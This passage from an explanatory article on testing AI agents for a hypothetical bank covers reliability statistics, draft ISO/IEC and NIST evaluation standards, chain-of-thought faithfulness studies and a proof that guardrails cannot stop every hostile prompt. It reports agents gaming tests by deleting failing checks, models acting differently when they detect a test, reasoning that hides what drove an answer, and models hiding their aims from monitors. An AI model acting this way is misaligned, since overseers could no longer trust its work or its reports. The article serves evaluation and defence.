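Both agents meet the threshold on average success. But the bank could have staff handle the cases B is known to fail, whereas it wouldn't know when to distrust A. A threshold for an agent therefore has to state the number of runs and how testers combine the results. The Princeton researchers want test protocols to require repeated runs. They also found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily, so the bank shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

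Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. An average failure rate also counts a badly formatted reply the same as a payment to the wrong person, which is much worse, so the bank needs a separate and much lower limit for wrong payments. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need about 3,000 independent tasks with no wrong payments to show that they occur in fewer than one task in 1,000.

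The marking can be wrong too. Suppose an LLM judges 1,000 answers, catching 18 of the 20 bad ones but wrongly failing 49 of the 980 good ones. The measured failure rate would be 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. With a limit of 5%, the bank would reject an assistant that should have passed. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample.

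### What do the new documents require?

Standards bodies are writing documents that deal with some of these problems. Most are still drafts.

| Document | Stage | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of testing AI | Published November 2025 | Requirements and guidance for choosing tests according to risk |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Draft technical specification, 2026 | Guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation |
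| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Approved project | Guidance on planning, carrying out and reporting attacks by testers |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text systems | Approved project, with a working draft | Requirements and guidance for assessing generative systems that turn text into text |
| ISO/IEC 23282, language processing | Draft International Standard, 2026 | Requirements for using metrics and test resources |
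| NIST AI 800-2, benchmarks | Public draft, January 2026 | Voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting tests |
| NIST AI 800-3, statistics | Published February 2026 | Methods for estimating uncertainty |
| NIST AI 200-2, custom evaluations | Public draft, August 2026 | A four-stage method for designing tests |

The published part of the 42119 series (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to apply the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. Those standards start from risk, so the bank would test refunds more thoroughly than small talk. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2026) covers formal methods, which require an exact property to prove, so it would help more with the refund limit than with the model's prose.

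Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025. It is meant for every kind of AI and covers choosing objectives and routes of attack, and writing the report.

Part 8, an ISO/IEC proposal that Singapore supports, is closest to the bank's needs. It combines red teaming with benchmarking, which compares answers with criteria fixed in advance. The red teaming covers only attacks through prompts, so it would not reveal whether someone had corrupted the training data. The proposal also rules out specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could conform by trying 50 prompts and another by trying 50,000. If neither found a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 6% for the first and 0.006% for the second.

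ISO/IEC 23282 is now a Draft International Standard and a draft European standard (ISO/IEC, 2026), although ISO's catalogue lists it as a committee draft. It describes how to measure the quality of a language system's results, so it can supply the metric for a robustness test.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the AI 800-2 draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. In the draft, evaluators define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark that measures it, run the test and report the results. The draft suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The individual results and transcripts would let the bank distinguish agent A from agent B.

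The International Network built on this draft in July 2026. Its guide recommends that evaluators record the prompts, the settings and the company that runs the model, because two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities. It also recommends that evaluators keep the questions they use to improve a prompt separate from those they use for the final score. If the bank rewrote its instructions until the assistant passed 200 test questions, that result would be weak evidence of how well the assistant would answer new ones.

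AI 800-3 deals with the arithmetic. Ten runs on each of 100 questions give 1,000 results, but not 1,000 independent ones, because an easy question is easy every time. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models that separate a model's ability from the difficulty of each question. A simple version is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the model's ability and b is how easy the question is. They applied this kind of method to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks, and NIST reports that it often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

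NIST's other drafts are broader. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes AI 200-2 as a way for organisations to build their own tests, including for agents, instead of all using the same one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027, concerns uplift (how much more people can do with a system's help) rather than robustness.

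The standards remain weakest for agents. The International Network's guide leaves out agent evaluations and red teaming, though many of its practices still apply. Existing agent benchmarks can't simply fill the gap. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits often found faults in widely used ones, including incomplete checks of the result and test environments that an agent could exploit. For example, an agent might delete a failing software test instead of fixing the program. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but an LLM can do this without being programmed to.

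### Can a model explain itself?

When an LLM explains an answer, the explanation is another output of the same network. Its clear prose makes the LLM look more interpretable than an image classifier, but a model trained on human writing can produce good-sounding reasons whether or not they affected its answer. If the assistant refuses a refund because the customer wrote in broken English, it can still cite the bank's rules on fees. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 6254, that explanation is a justification and not a rationale, as was Claude's description of adding 36 and 59 by the school method.

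Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could be more informative, because the text can influence the answer. To test how much it reveals, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it did not acknowledge the hint, so greater length does not make an explanation more reliable.

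*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models systematically gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. The 0.04% is consistent with the 25% for the same model, because a model can avoid contradicting itself and still leave out what influenced it.

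Written reasoning is more revealing when a model needs it to solve the problem. Using a hint on a multiple-choice question takes almost no work, so the model can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding their aims in tasks that required several written steps. So if an agent writes that it plans to cheat, the bank should take this seriously, but it shouldn't treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that the agent isn't cheating.

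The bank can run a version of the hint test without seeing inside the model. It can change only the customer's name or the quality of the English in a request, send each version several times, and check whether the decisions change. If they do and the reasoning never mentions the name or the English, the explanations are unfaithful on that point.

### Can a fixed set of rules stop every attack?

Developers put guardrails around LLMs, such as filters that block forbidden requests. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against hostile prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

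The proof treats all the guardrails together as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. In the ideal version, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
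2. Suppose the checker can verify the statement for at least one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and output that prompt.
3. This search program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits.
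4. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. It holds when there are far fewer rules than possible hostile prompts and the system has programs to output every string up to that limit.

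Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The statement it puts beyond the checker's reach is about program length, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to output it. For example, the theorem also applies to an assistant that accepts five fixed questions and rejects everything else, yet that assistant lets no forbidden prompt through.

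The practical argument is stronger and doesn't depend on Gödel. An assistant that answers open questions has to accept wordings that nobody has checked. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, so no laboratory could try them all. Language is also ambiguous, so the same sentence can be a history question or a request for help with a crime. Attackers keep learning, so a good test result may be out of date within months.

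NIST therefore recommends that organisations constantly search for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and that a prompt that defeats the old guardrails may fail against the updated ones. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

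DIS 24029-3 already requires organisations to retest in operation, but for attacks the test set has to change too. Suppose the bank updates its filter after finding 500 successful attack prompts, and the new filter blocks all 500. A red team then writes 500 new ones, and 60 succeed. This 12% success rate is more useful than the 0% for the old prompts, because the bank designed the update to block those. The bank should also repeat its ordinary tests, since a stricter filter may refuse honest customers. Some attacks will probably still get through, so the €50 refund limit belongs in the payment system rather than in the assistant's instructions.
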